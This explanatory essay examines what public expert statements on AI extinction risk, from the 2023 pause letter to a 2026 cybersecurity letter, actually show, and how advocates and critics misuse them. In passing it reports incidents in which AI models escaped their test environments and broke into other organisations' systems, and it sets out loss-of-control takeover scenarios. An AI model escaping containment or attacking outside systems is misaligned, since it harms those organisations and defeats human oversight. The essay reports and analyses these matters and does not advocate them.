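# What expert signature lists show about the risk of human extinction from AI

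## The dismissal and the signature lists that answered it

Since 2023, nonprofit groups and academics have published a series of short public statements on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), each signed by well-known scientists. Some of the statements mention human extinction as a possible outcome. When critics say that extinction from AI is science fiction and that no serious researcher believes in it, advocates often point to the signatories, who include winners of the top prize in computer science and the heads of the companies that build AI systems. Critics reply that a list proves nothing because it is only an appeal to authority, meaning an argument that a statement is true, or more likely to be true, because an expert believes it.

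Whether that reply works depends on what the advocate wanted the list to prove, and on what the people on it actually signed.

Extinction risk from AI is the chance that AI systems cause the death of every human. People who worry about it mostly describe two ways this could happen. Someone could use AI to make a weapon that nobody can contain, such as an engineered virus, or AI systems far more capable than humans could pursue goals that nobody intended, and nobody could stop them. Many writers instead use the broader terms "catastrophe" or "loss of control", which also cover outcomes that humanity survives, such as most people dying or humanity losing its say over its own future.

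Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who come up repeatedly in this debate, shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, the technique behind nearly all current AI. Fortune (2024) described the award as "basically the Nobel Prize of computer science". Hinton is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto who worked for Google until the spring of 2023 and has since won a Nobel Prize. Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and founded the research institute Mila there. Both have signed several warnings. LeCun, for years the best-known AI scientist at Meta, disagrees with them. He did not sign the most recent of the four main letters, in October 2026. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (Reuters, 2026) reports his view that recent security incidents at AI companies mainly reflect engineering failures,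 not existential risk.

### The four main lists

The earliest list came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on dangers from powerful technologies. Its *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, calls on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It says the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies will not act quickly. Much of the text concerns regulation, including auditing, liability for harm, watermarks on AI-generated material, and public money for safety research. It does not use the word "extinction". The closest passages are rhetorical questions, one about building nonhuman minds that might replace people and another about whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization".

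Anyone could sign this pause letter through FLI's website. Fortune (2023) reported over 1,100 signers on 29 March, among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Two days later, FLI claimed in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the signers included over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors. The number of signatures eventually reached 31,810. FLI staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Stuart Russell (a computer scientist at Berkeley) and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signers first saw it when FLI asked them to sign, and FLI acknowledged that not all of them agreed with every part.

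The open form also let malicious users add the names of people who had never signed, after someone shared the letter on social media before the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was ready to publish it. FLI said afterwards that it had improved its process and that all the names at the top of the list were genuine, but this guarantee didn't cover the rest of the list. FLI says it checks every name published on its open letters by email, filters for spam and duplicates, and has a member of its vetting team review the name. It labels a name "verified" only if it has also been in direct contact with the person or can link to a public declaration of signing.

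On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, here called the extinction statement. The statement is a single sentence of 22 words: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..."

The sentence does not call for a pause or a law, and it gives no deadline or probability. Meyer (2023) reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* that Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, defended the brevity by saying that with longer statements "people might object to small details". Several people who had not signed the March pause letter signed this one, including Hinton, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Altman had complained that the March letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Musk and Wozniak,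 the most famous signatories of the March letter, did not sign the May statement.

On the day of release, TIME reported that hundreds of scientists and experts had signed, and Complex's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Warn That Minimizing 'Risk of Extinction From AI'* put the number at more than 300. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) confirmed each signer by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The release lists the credentials that advocates like to repeat: the two most cited computer scientists (Hinton and Bengio), Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, and the chief executives of three leading AI companies. It notes that no leaders from Meta had signed.

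CAIS sorts the signers into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". Of the first fifty names, 29 are in the first group and 21 in the second, including Altman, Bill Gates, a member of the US Congress and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. According to the release, three signers have won the Turing Award. Two are Hinton and Bengio, who shared the 2018 prize with LeCun, and the third is Martin Hellman, who won for cryptography and whom CAIS lists under "Other Notable Figures".

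The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also organised the third list, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025. Superintelligence here means AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The signers call for a prohibition on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Extinction comes up only in a paragraph of context above the statement, as the last in a series of worries that starts with people becoming economically obsolete.

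This list is by far the largest and the most mixed. Fortune (2025) reported more than 1,000 signatories at the launch, naming Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Wozniak alongside Prince Harry, the musician will.i.am and Steve Bannon, the strategist and ally of Donald Trump. By the end of the month the total was almost 65,000, including eight Nobel laureates and some researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to the FLI newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. A later tally of 71,390 included 5,000 signatures from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, and FLI has since reported 134,015. At that size, most signers are clearly members of the public.

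The fourth list, *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), is small and academic. It appeared on 13 October 2026 with 420 signatories, from 34 countries by Reuters's count. Each entry gives the signatory's title, institution and country, so readers can look the person up. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed it, told the Canadian technology outlet BetaKit that he and his colleagues had drafted the letter after talking with people in both AI and computer security (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026).

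The occasion was a run of incidents in which AI models got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The signers make three recommendations:

- Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should adopt strong containment at once, and should start by disconnecting such models from the internet.
- In consultation with governments and experts, an international body should set standards for containment and for alignment (the work of making AI systems behave as people intend), and should keep a record of containment failures.
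- Organisations must report security incidents of this kind to that body, and the reports should eventually become public.

The text does not mention extinction. The drafters left room to read the incidents either as showing the need for better alignment or as a careless lapse in ordinary security practice. The second reading is fairly close to LeCun's own view, though he did not sign.

### What the signers agreed to

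These requests differ, and a person can consistently support one and reject another. Altman objected to the pause but endorsed making extinction risk a global priority. Wozniak did the reverse, then signed the call for a prohibition in 2025. Bengio signed all four texts, and Hinton signed all but the first. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause".

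Only the extinction statement has the word "extinction" in the sentence that people signed. An advocate who presents the October 2026 letter as 420 scientists warning of human extinction misdescribes it. Adding up the totals of the four lists is also misleading, because many of the prominent names appear on several of them and the public can sign the two FLI lists.

Readers could make a similar mistake with a September 2026 news story, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), by taking its headline to mean that the signers of 2023 had renewed their statement. The warning came from one man, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic on 8 September. In a post on the social network X, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could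 kill everyone before the end of the decade.

Semafor named two pioneers who backed Coxon, but they gave their own assessments of the danger and did not repeat his claim about what AI developers believe, which included a date. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety, had long expected gradual progress and a good outcome. He now saw "meaningful risk" that humans would very soon lose control of AI, disastrously and permanently. He added that "most people could die", which is not extinction. Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate".

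Others joined in over the same few days. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was also alarmed, but wrote that he did not know his probability of literal extinction. Samuel Marks, also at Anthropic, observed that more senior employees tended to be more worried, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). A Pentagon official dismissed it all as a "doom loop", so the dismissal that started the argument is still being made. These were all individual posts and interviews with no common text to sign, so none of them counts as a signature.

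### Five claims a list might support

An advocate who cites a signature list may be arguing for any of five conclusions, and in conversation people switch between them without noticing. The following sections examine how much signatures support each one.

| Claim | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existence claim | Some credentialed AI researchers take extinction risk from AI seriously. | "Geoffrey Hinton has a Turing Award, and he thinks AI could wipe us out." |
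| Credibility claim | The concern deserves examination and should not be dismissed unheard. | "Hear the argument out before you call it science fiction." |
| Prevalence claim | A stated share of AI researchers (many, most) hold the concern. | "Most people in the field are worried about this." |
| Probability claim | The chance of AI-caused catastrophe is at least some stated number. | "There is at least a one in ten chance that this ends in disaster." |
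| Priority claim | Reducing the risk should rank high among public aims, whatever its exact probability. | "Governments should work on this as hard as they work on preventing pandemics." |

The extinction statement is almost word for word a priority claim. It gives no share of researchers and no number, so an advocate who wants either has to infer it from the signatures. The critic in the opening exchange denied a more basic claim, that any serious researcher holds the concern.

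## What "no serious researcher believes this" asserts, and what refutes it

The sentence "no serious researcher believes this" can mean at least four things, and evidence that refutes one may not refute the others.

- None do. No qualified researcher thinks that AI could cause human extinction. One qualified researcher who thinks so refutes this.
- Few do. This is a claim about proportion. A list of believers cannot refute it, because the list does not show how many researchers disagree. That takes a count of the field or a fair sample of it.
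- Those who do are not the relevant experts. Refuting this takes an argument about which kind of expertise the question calls for.
- Anyone who believes it is not serious, by definition. Nothing can refute this, because the speaker disqualifies each counterexample for being one.

### None do

Taken literally, the claim that "no serious researcher believes this" is false. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, and nobody doubts that he is a serious researcher. His estimate may be wrong, but it still refutes a claim about what researchers believe.

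Two of the sharpest critics of the September 2026 warnings regard the extinction scenario as fantasy, but they reject the objection that Hinton and the others don't mean what they say. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) said that many people who make such claims "seem genuinely to believe them". In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) saw "good reason to believe" that at least some AI companies really think this way.

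The literal version is still common in conversation. In June 2017, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander complained on his blog, Slate Star Codex, that he had lost count of the people who told him no serious AI researcher saw any chance of human-level AI before 2050. A new survey with 352 respondents had just found a few dozen who were certain it would arrive by then. The claim he kept hearing was about dates, not danger, but it has the same form, and counterexamples refute it in the same way.

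Sometimes the critic's own evidence includes counterexamples. MacDonald opens *Do AI experts think of AI as an existential threat to humanity?* with the answer "they don't", then reports how ten AI experts answered the question on the website Metafact. Six said "unlikely" and two "extremely unlikely", but one said "likely" and one "near certain".

### Alexander's list of 2015

Well before the four signature lists, advocates answered the dismissal by naming people who took the risk seriously. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a May 2015 Slate Star Codex post, Alexander recalled that when he first took an interest, around 2007, people told him to come back when anyone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed it. After Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk said publicly that they were worried, the objection became that no real expert in the field agreed with them.

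The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam had just made that objection in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015). He pointed out that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers, asked what "actual AI researchers" thought, and quoted four, all unworried: Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni and Michael Littman. Alexander called this cherry-picking and wrote what he described as a counter-list.

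To get on Alexander's list, a person had to be a full professor with many highly cited papers or a respected scientist at a big company, work in AI or machine learning, and have made several strong statements on the subject. Alexander profiled ten contemporary researchers, including Stuart Russell, the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, Jürgen Schmidhuber, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most-used textbook on reinforcement learning (training a system by reward). Alexander also included two dead pioneers, Alan Turing and I. J. Good. He quoted each person, often at length, instead of collecting signatures, so a reader could see roughly what each of them thought.

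The researchers on the list held different views. Their statements only had to support "some kind of view about a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk", so a researcher could qualify by expecting superintelligence without fearing it. The singularity is the point at which machines start designing better machines and leave humans behind. The roboticist Hans Moravec looked forward to robots as humanity's heirs. Schmidhuber said only that Russell's concerns "seem reasonable". Russell himself wrote of "perhaps even species-ending problems", and David McAllester, a former MIT professor, reportedly called self-improving machines an "incredibly dangerous scenario". So fewer than twelve people on the list were worried about extinction, but Russell's view alone refutes the claim that no serious researcher is.

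Alexander feared that the list would make the field look split into believers and sceptics. In his view the two camps mostly agreed that human-level AI was not close, that banning research would be foolish, and that a few bright people should start on the problem. He quoted LeCun, the most vocal sceptic, saying that even a very unlikely and very distant AI uprising was something "we still need to think about". He thought the serious disagreement was over how soon to start preparing. To estimate what researchers in general believed, he used a survey rather than his twelve names, and he warned that people who took human-level AI seriously might have been more likely to answer it.

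Other advocates were less careful with the list than he was. On 24 May, Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, wrote on the Future of Life Institute's website that Alexander had done "a comprehensive review of the opinions of prominent AI researchers". It was not comprehensive, since the selection criteria she reproduced show that he chose people for holding one kind of view. That August, Muehlhauser (2015), in *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks*, filed Alexander's post under "Mainstream acceptance of AI risks", which a dozen hand-picked names can't establish.

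### Few do

Some critics claim, more carefully, that most researchers do not share the concern, and a list of names cannot refute that. In the week after the extinction statement came out, Ng (2023) wrote in *Existential Risk?* that, according to Stanford computer scientist Chris Manning, the AI community has "a large, quiet majority" that builds useful software and does not share the views of the "loud AI Safety crowd". Ng, who founded the Google Brain project, said he struggled to see how AI could cause extinction but really respected Bengio and Hinton, who had signed. He accepted that serious researchers held the concern, though he thought they were mistaken.

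Citing the 300 or so names on the extinction statement does not answer Manning, because his claim is about the share of researchers who hold a view. Even if all 300 were AI researchers, which they were not, they would make up 30% of a field of 1,000 but only 1% of a field of 30,000. Manning also describes his majority as quiet, so its members would be unlikely to sign a list on either side. Critics rarely say what share would count as "few", though, which makes it hard to tell when a survey has proved them wrong.

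Very small polls don't help. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* asked five experts that question, and three said no. In MacDonald's count, two of ten AI experts leaned toward yes. Those ten weren't a random sample of the field, but even if they had been, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

In his 2017 post, Alexander wrote that anyone who said real AI researchers don't believe in safety research was by then "just empirically wrong". But he said he could not yet claim that most of them wanted more of it, because 47% did in the new survey.

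### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

Etzioni, a computer scientist who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to measure the proportion. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are chosen for significant contributions to the field, usually over ten years or more. The survey used the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked only one question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

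Eighty fellows (41%) replied, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. None chose the next 10 years. Six (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose never.

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, in an article arguing against Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had done much to spread the worry and had cited surveys of AI researchers. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so he counted the fellows who said "more than 25 years" and those who said "never", together 92.5% of the replies, as seeing no threat. The article has had two titles. "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity" reads as if no experts do. The title that AI Impacts gives begins "Most Experts Say", which is a claim about proportion. So is the subtitle, according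 to which few of "the people who should really know" believe AI is a threat.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Their main objection was that Etzioni had asked only about a date and inferred from the answers whether respondents saw a threat. Russell was himself a counterexample. He was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted him as unconcerned. Bostrom would have fallen into the same group, because he had written that the researchers in his own surveys put too little weight on late dates.

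The inference works only with the extra premise that a danger more than 25 years away is no danger now. Dafoe and Russell answered that the same reasoning would tell people to ignore climate change. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two worried writers had already said that they expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tend to, but wanted research to begin anyway because making such systems safe would probably take several decades.

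Dafoe and Russell also pointed out that the same data would have supported the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. They recalled that Lord Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. The story is a good warning against confident answers of "never", but also against relying on eminent scientists, as advocates may do when they cite signature lists.

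Their own figures on the share of researchers who were concerned were not much better than Etzioni's. They cited a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers that Bostrom had co-run. More than half of the respondents gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". That survey did ask about harm, but only 29 of the 100 replied, and "on balance bad" covers many outcomes besides extinction.

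Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016 and listed three points of agreement. The first was that both sides should avoid personal attacks, and he apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. The second was that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data, and he said his article had offered "unique data". The third was that the media had misrepresented what Bostrom's work implied. He wrote that "time will tell" on everything else. He did not address the objection that his question never mentioned a threat.

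That objection is correct, and it undermines most of the poll's conclusion. The 20 fellows who answered "never" can't consistently fear superintelligence, but they are only a quarter of those who replied and about a tenth of those asked. The poll doesn't show whether the other 60 saw a threat, though Russell was one of them and did. Etzioni's real disagreement with Russell seems to have been about urgency. In a later article, which the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* summarises, he named developments that should start people worrying, such as fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. This position is easier to argue with than an appeal to what most experts think, because he said in advance what would change his mind.

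### The wrong experts

In 2015 the usual complaint was that the worried people did not work in AI. LeCun, quoted on Marginal Revolution, said that most people who asked about AI removing its own safeguards were not AI researchers "or even computer scientists". By 2026 many of the worried people did work in AI, and critics held that against them. According to the subtitle of Ball's September article, working in the industry "makes them less reliable commentators, not more". A month later, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball attacked the assumption that the people who make the technology "know best" and quoted the linguist Emily Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

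These critics give reasons, and more names on a list would not answer them. Ball objected that nobody had asked how Evan Hubinger of Anthropic arrived at his figure of more than 10%, which looked "plucked out of thin air". He also thought any outsider could have made up the scenario Jacob Coxon offered on television. Marcus granted that Coxon could testify to what people at AI companies think, but doubted that those people understand much beyond their technical work. He said they seem to know nothing about how wars are fought, although their scenario amounts to a war between humans and machines.

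The two arguments cover different people. Ball's point about the industry does not apply to academics such as Bengio and Russell, or to Hinton, who has left Google. Ball made a separate argument against Hinton, writing that Hinton's claims about AI and consciousness leave cognitive scientists "with their heads in their hands". Marcus's point covers all three, but it applies equally to computer scientists who are sure that humanity would survive, such as LeCun.

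In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had already used the same argument against the sceptics. Under the heading "Wrong Experts", he wrote that most AI researchers are not AI safety researchers, and that knowing how to build a system is different from knowing how it might fail. In his analogy, an expert on cement need not know where to put a building's emergency exits. He thought working in the industry biases people too, but towards denial, because their salaries and stock options depend on AI development continuing. Yampolskiy is hardly neutral himself. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites his estimate of a 99% chance of catastrophe, alongside LeCun's of effectively zero.

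In the comments under his 2015 list, Alexander said he didn't mind people distrusting AI researchers as biased, as long as they didn't also distrust everyone else as ignorant, because then "you've successfully ruled out ever trusting anyone". A commenter, Steve Johnson, replied that both groups could be untrustworthy for different reasons. Johnson is right that this is possible, but someone who holds both views has given up on expert opinion altogether, and can't then cite the unworried majority as evidence of safety. A separate literature covers which experts are relevant, and the answer has to apply to both sides.

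### When "serious" does the work

The circular version is hard to find in print, because it appears only when someone offers a counterexample and the speaker rejects that researcher solely for holding the belief. Philosophers call this the "no true Scotsman" fallacy. Words like "serious", "real" and "genuine" can lead to this fallacy, but they are not circular in themselves. A Popular Science article quoted by Alexander claimed that "genuine A.I. researchers", whom it described as people who "grapple with making systems that work at all", are not worried about superintelligence. Anyone can check whether a person meets that standard without asking what they believe about extinction. Russell and Legg met it in 2015, so the claim was false but not circular.

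Advocates can make the same mistake. Yampolskiy quotes a definition of sceptics as people who doubt the "scientific consensus of the AI Safety community". Many people join that community because they are already worried, so if only its members count as experts, nearly all experts will be concerned, whatever the rest of the field thinks.

The table classifies published and reported dismissals by what they literally assert. Several rely on more than one reading, and the table classifies those by the main one.

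| Date | Dismissal | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | An AAAI panel reported "overall skepticism" about a large-scale loss of control of AI systems (in Yampolskiy) | Few do |
| 2015 | Popular Science: "genuine A.I. researchers" are not worried (in Slate Star Codex) | None do |
| May 2015 | Naam: Musk, Hawking and Gates are not AI researchers (in Marginal Revolution) | Not the relevant experts |
| September 2016 | Etzioni: few of "the people who should really know" see a threat (in Dafoe and Russell) | Few do |
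| By June 2017 | Unnamed people: no serious researcher expects human-level AI before 2050 (in Slate Star Codex) | None do, about timing |
| June 2023 | Manning: a "large, quiet majority" does not share the concern (in Ng) | Few do |
| Undated | MacDonald: AI experts "don't" think of AI as an existential threat | None do |
| 10 September 2026 | Marcus: staff at AI companies believe it but lack the broader expertise | Not the relevant experts |
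| 14 September 2026 | Ball: working in the industry makes people less reliable on the subject | Not the relevant experts |

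## Showing that the concern is widely held: the organisers' stated aim

In the preamble to the extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) said it was meant to "open up discussion", because "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and "to create common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures" who take those risks seriously. Both purposes concern what people think and feel able to say. If critics call the list an appeal to authority, the organisers can therefore reply that they never offered it as proof that AI is dangerous. Someone who cites Hinton's signature to show that he is worried is treating him as an authority only on his own views.

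Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, gave the New York Times much the same account on the day of release. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, quoted him calling the letter a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. Hendrycks said there was "a very common misconception, even in the A.I. community", that there were only "a handful of doomers" (a mocking word for people who expect AI to end in disaster). He hoped that keeping the text short would unite experts who disagreed about which risks mattered and how to prevent them.

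The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reused the wording in October 2025. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints the preamble to FLI's statement, which aimed to create common knowledge of a "growing number of experts and public figures" "who oppose a rush to superintelligence". Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, signed both this statement and the 2023 one. Opposing a course of action is a stronger position to make known than taking a risk seriously, which is what the 2023 signers did.

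Neither organisation said what share of researchers was concerned, so the preambles commit the organisers only to the existence claim and, because they want open discussion, to the credibility claim. Hendrycks went slightly further when he told Roose that "many people" had private concerns, which isn't quite a prevalence claim, though a listener could easily take it for one.

### From private worry to common knowledge

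The organisers' reply depends on the technical meaning of "common knowledge". Suppose many researchers are worried about extinction. If each keeps her worry to herself, there are only private beliefs. If everyone learns that many are worried, that fact is mutual knowledge, but each person may still think she alone has learned it. It becomes common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

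The philosopher David Lewis analysed the idea in *Convention* (1969) to explain customs such as driving on one side of the road. Drivers keep to the right because they expect others to, and because they know that others expect it of them. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe applied the idea to public ceremonies and Super Bowl advertisements. Some acts make sense only if other people do them too, such as joining a protest or buying a computer that needs many users to be useful. Chwe argued that, for such acts, people respond more to a message when they can see everyone else receiving it.

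The economist Timur Kuran explained in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) how a widespread opinion can stay hidden. People sometimes misrepresent their views in public because of social pressure, which he called "preference falsification". When enough people do this, everyone misjudges what everyone else thinks, and a common opinion looks rare. Kuran thought this was why the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 surprised even their opponents. Hendrycks was in effect describing a milder form of preference falsification among AI researchers, in which people keep quiet instead of lying.

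In a hypothetical department of ten AI researchers, eight privately consider extinction from AI a serious possibility. Each of the eight fears looking like a crank and will speak up only if she expects at least three colleagues to do the same.

1. At first nobody has said anything. Each of the eight takes the silence to mean that her colleagues aren't worried, expects none of them to speak, and says nothing herself. Her silence then misleads the others in the same way.
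2. Someone runs an anonymous survey and emails the result, eight out of ten, to each researcher separately. Now all ten know the number. But a worried researcher doesn't know whether the others opened the email, so she can't count on three of them to speak. Even if the head of department reads the result aloud at a meeting, which makes it common knowledge, she may wait for the others to go first while they wait for her.
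3. An organiser visits the ten one by one with a one-sentence statement and promises to publish it only if at least four people sign. Signing is now safe, because nobody can end up exposed alone. All eight sign, and the names appear together on a public page. Each signer sees seven others there and knows that they can see her. When a journalist rings the next day, she says what she thinks.

None of the ten has learned anything new about AI systems, so a researcher who put the chance of extinction at 10% has no new technical reason to change her estimate. She has learned what seven colleagues think, but whether that should change her estimate is a separate question about deference to experts.

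The sociologist Mark Granovetter pointed out in 1978 that how many others must act before a person will join them can matter as much as what she believes. Suppose one of the eight researchers will speak regardless, another will speak once one colleague has, another once two have, and so on up to seven. The first speaks, the second joins her, and soon all eight have spoken without any list. If the second researcher instead needs two colleagues to speak before her, the first still speaks but nobody follows. The first researcher then looks eccentric, although the other seven agree with her.

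CAIS recruited signatories in stages. According to Roose, it first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely and so had little need for others to sign with him. The sentence then reached several of the big AI companies, where some employees signed it.

It is hard to say how much hidden worry the list brought out, and Hendrycks offered no count. Some of the best-known signers had already made their worry public, Hinton by resigning and Sam Altman by telling a Senate subcommittee that same month that the technology could "go quite wrong". If the list made it easier for anyone to speak, it probably helped less famous researchers and employees, who would have had more to lose by going first.

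The mechanism can also silence sceptics. Once eight colleagues have signed, the two unworried researchers in the example may prefer to keep their doubts to themselves. Chris Manning says a "large, quiet majority" of AI researchers don't share the concern. If he is right, they would be an example of this. Kuran's theory alone doesn't show which group is hiding its views.

### Signing a goal without a plan

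When a statement is short enough for hundreds of people to sign, each of them can mean something different by it. That was the main complaint about FLI's 2025 statement. Of the critics, Mowshowitz took Dean Ball most seriously. Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House earlier that year, called the statement counterproductive and silly.

He argued that unless countries coordinated, someone would build superintelligence soon after it became technically possible, whatever the signers wanted. If countries agreed on a ban, the organisation enforcing it would need enormous power, which he considered worse. He said a version that spelled any of this out "would not feel nice to sign". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed this and called the text a "Stop AI" letter.

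Scott Alexander, who wrote the 2015 list of worried researchers, defended vague statements of intent, arguing that people first make it common knowledge that they care about something and then work out specific plans. He also questioned Dean Ball's picture of how a ban would work, and asked why even that kind of ban would be worse than doing nothing. Ball granted that a comparison with the abolition of slavery made some sense, and said he would have kept quiet if the signers had only written that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the condition that developers must first show it to be safe, because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under that rule.

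Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised because he had assumed that FLI included the condition as a compromise to win over people like Dean Ball.

Max Tegmark, the president of FLI, compared the statement to the campaign against child labour, saying that reformers were right to demand a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Dean Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to implement, and that he and Tegmark disagreed about the nature of intelligence. Ball preferred practical, incremental work. Mowshowitz did not object to such work but didn't expect it to be enough, and saw no reason why it should displace "the creation of common knowledge".

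Alexander and Tegmark are right that people can agree on an aim before they agree on the means, and finding out how many share the aim is useful. But FLI asked people to call for a prohibition and to name the conditions for lifting it. That is already part of a policy, so Dean Ball could fairly ask how it would work. His objection has much less force against the extinction statement, whose signers asked only that reducing the risk be a priority. That request is so limited that the signatures show very little. Altman and Bengio both signed, but nobody can infer from this that they agree on any specific measure.

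A list can also spread a false impression. Mowshowitz thought FLI's pause letter too flawed to sign, but at first he was glad it existed. He now calls that a mistake. He says opponents have used the letter ever since as "a club" against anyone who worries about advanced AI, as though they had all wanted a pause. He thinks this also weakened the extinction statement.

### How advocates use the lists

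Many uses of the lists stay within the organisers' modest aim. One signer of the extinction statement almost always shows a slide with the text and some of the names in talks to charities, business leaders and government officials, so that the audience can see the subject deserves a hearing. Don Beyer, a Democratic member of the US Congress, also stayed within that aim when he signed the 2025 statement, writing that policymakers "must consider the potential danger" raised by "these leading thinkers".

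Others go further and make claims about how common a view is. Tristan Harris, who campaigns against harmful technology, announced that he had signed alongside "hundreds of other prominent" people and added, "An important global consensus is emerging." A list of signatures can't support that claim. Another signer, Jeffrey Ladish, wrote that "most leading AI researchers agree superintelligence is possible". His claim is about how many researchers think superintelligence is possible, not how many are worried about it.

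The clearest example of moving from "experts are worried" to "the danger is real" came the day after the extinction statement. In *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, a report for the Australian broadcaster ABC, Vincent quoted Connor Leahy, then head of the AI company Conjecture. Leahy said the statement showed that "it is commonly accepted that the threats from AI are real", and added in the same sentence that people working on the technology take the threats seriously. The point about people working on the technology follows from the signatures, but "commonly accepted" adds a claim about how widespread the view is and, to most listeners, the sentence also implies that the threats are real.

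A change of verb is often enough to turn a claim that experts are concerned about a risk into a claim that the risk exists. In the preamble, CAIS wrote of experts who "take" risks "seriously", which people can do even if the risks turn out not to exist. Speaking to Vincent, Hendrycks welcomed the fact that experts from other countries "recognise these risks", which implies that the risks are real. He also told Vincent directly that AI "poses serious risks of human extinction". He was entitled to give his own opinion, but he gave it while explaining why CAIS had published the names.

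Journalists exaggerated more than the advocates did. PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* said in its subheading that leading minds had "proclaimed that we are facing an 'extinction crisis'". The signers did not proclaim a crisis, and the phrase "extinction crisis" does not appear in the sentence they signed.

| Who | Use of the list | Claim it makes | Do the signatures support it? |
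|---|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz | The 2023 statement was "the creation of common knowledge" | Existence | Yes |
| Beyer (in Mowshowitz) | Policymakers "must consider the potential danger" | Credibility | Yes, if expert concern earns a hearing |
| Harris (in Mowshowitz) | A "global consensus is emerging" | Prevalence | No |
| Leahy (in Vincent) | It is "commonly accepted" that the threats "are real" | Prevalence, sliding to "the danger is real" | No |
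| Hendrycks (in Vincent) | Experts abroad "recognise these risks" | Existence, sliding to "the danger is real" | Only that the experts are concerned |
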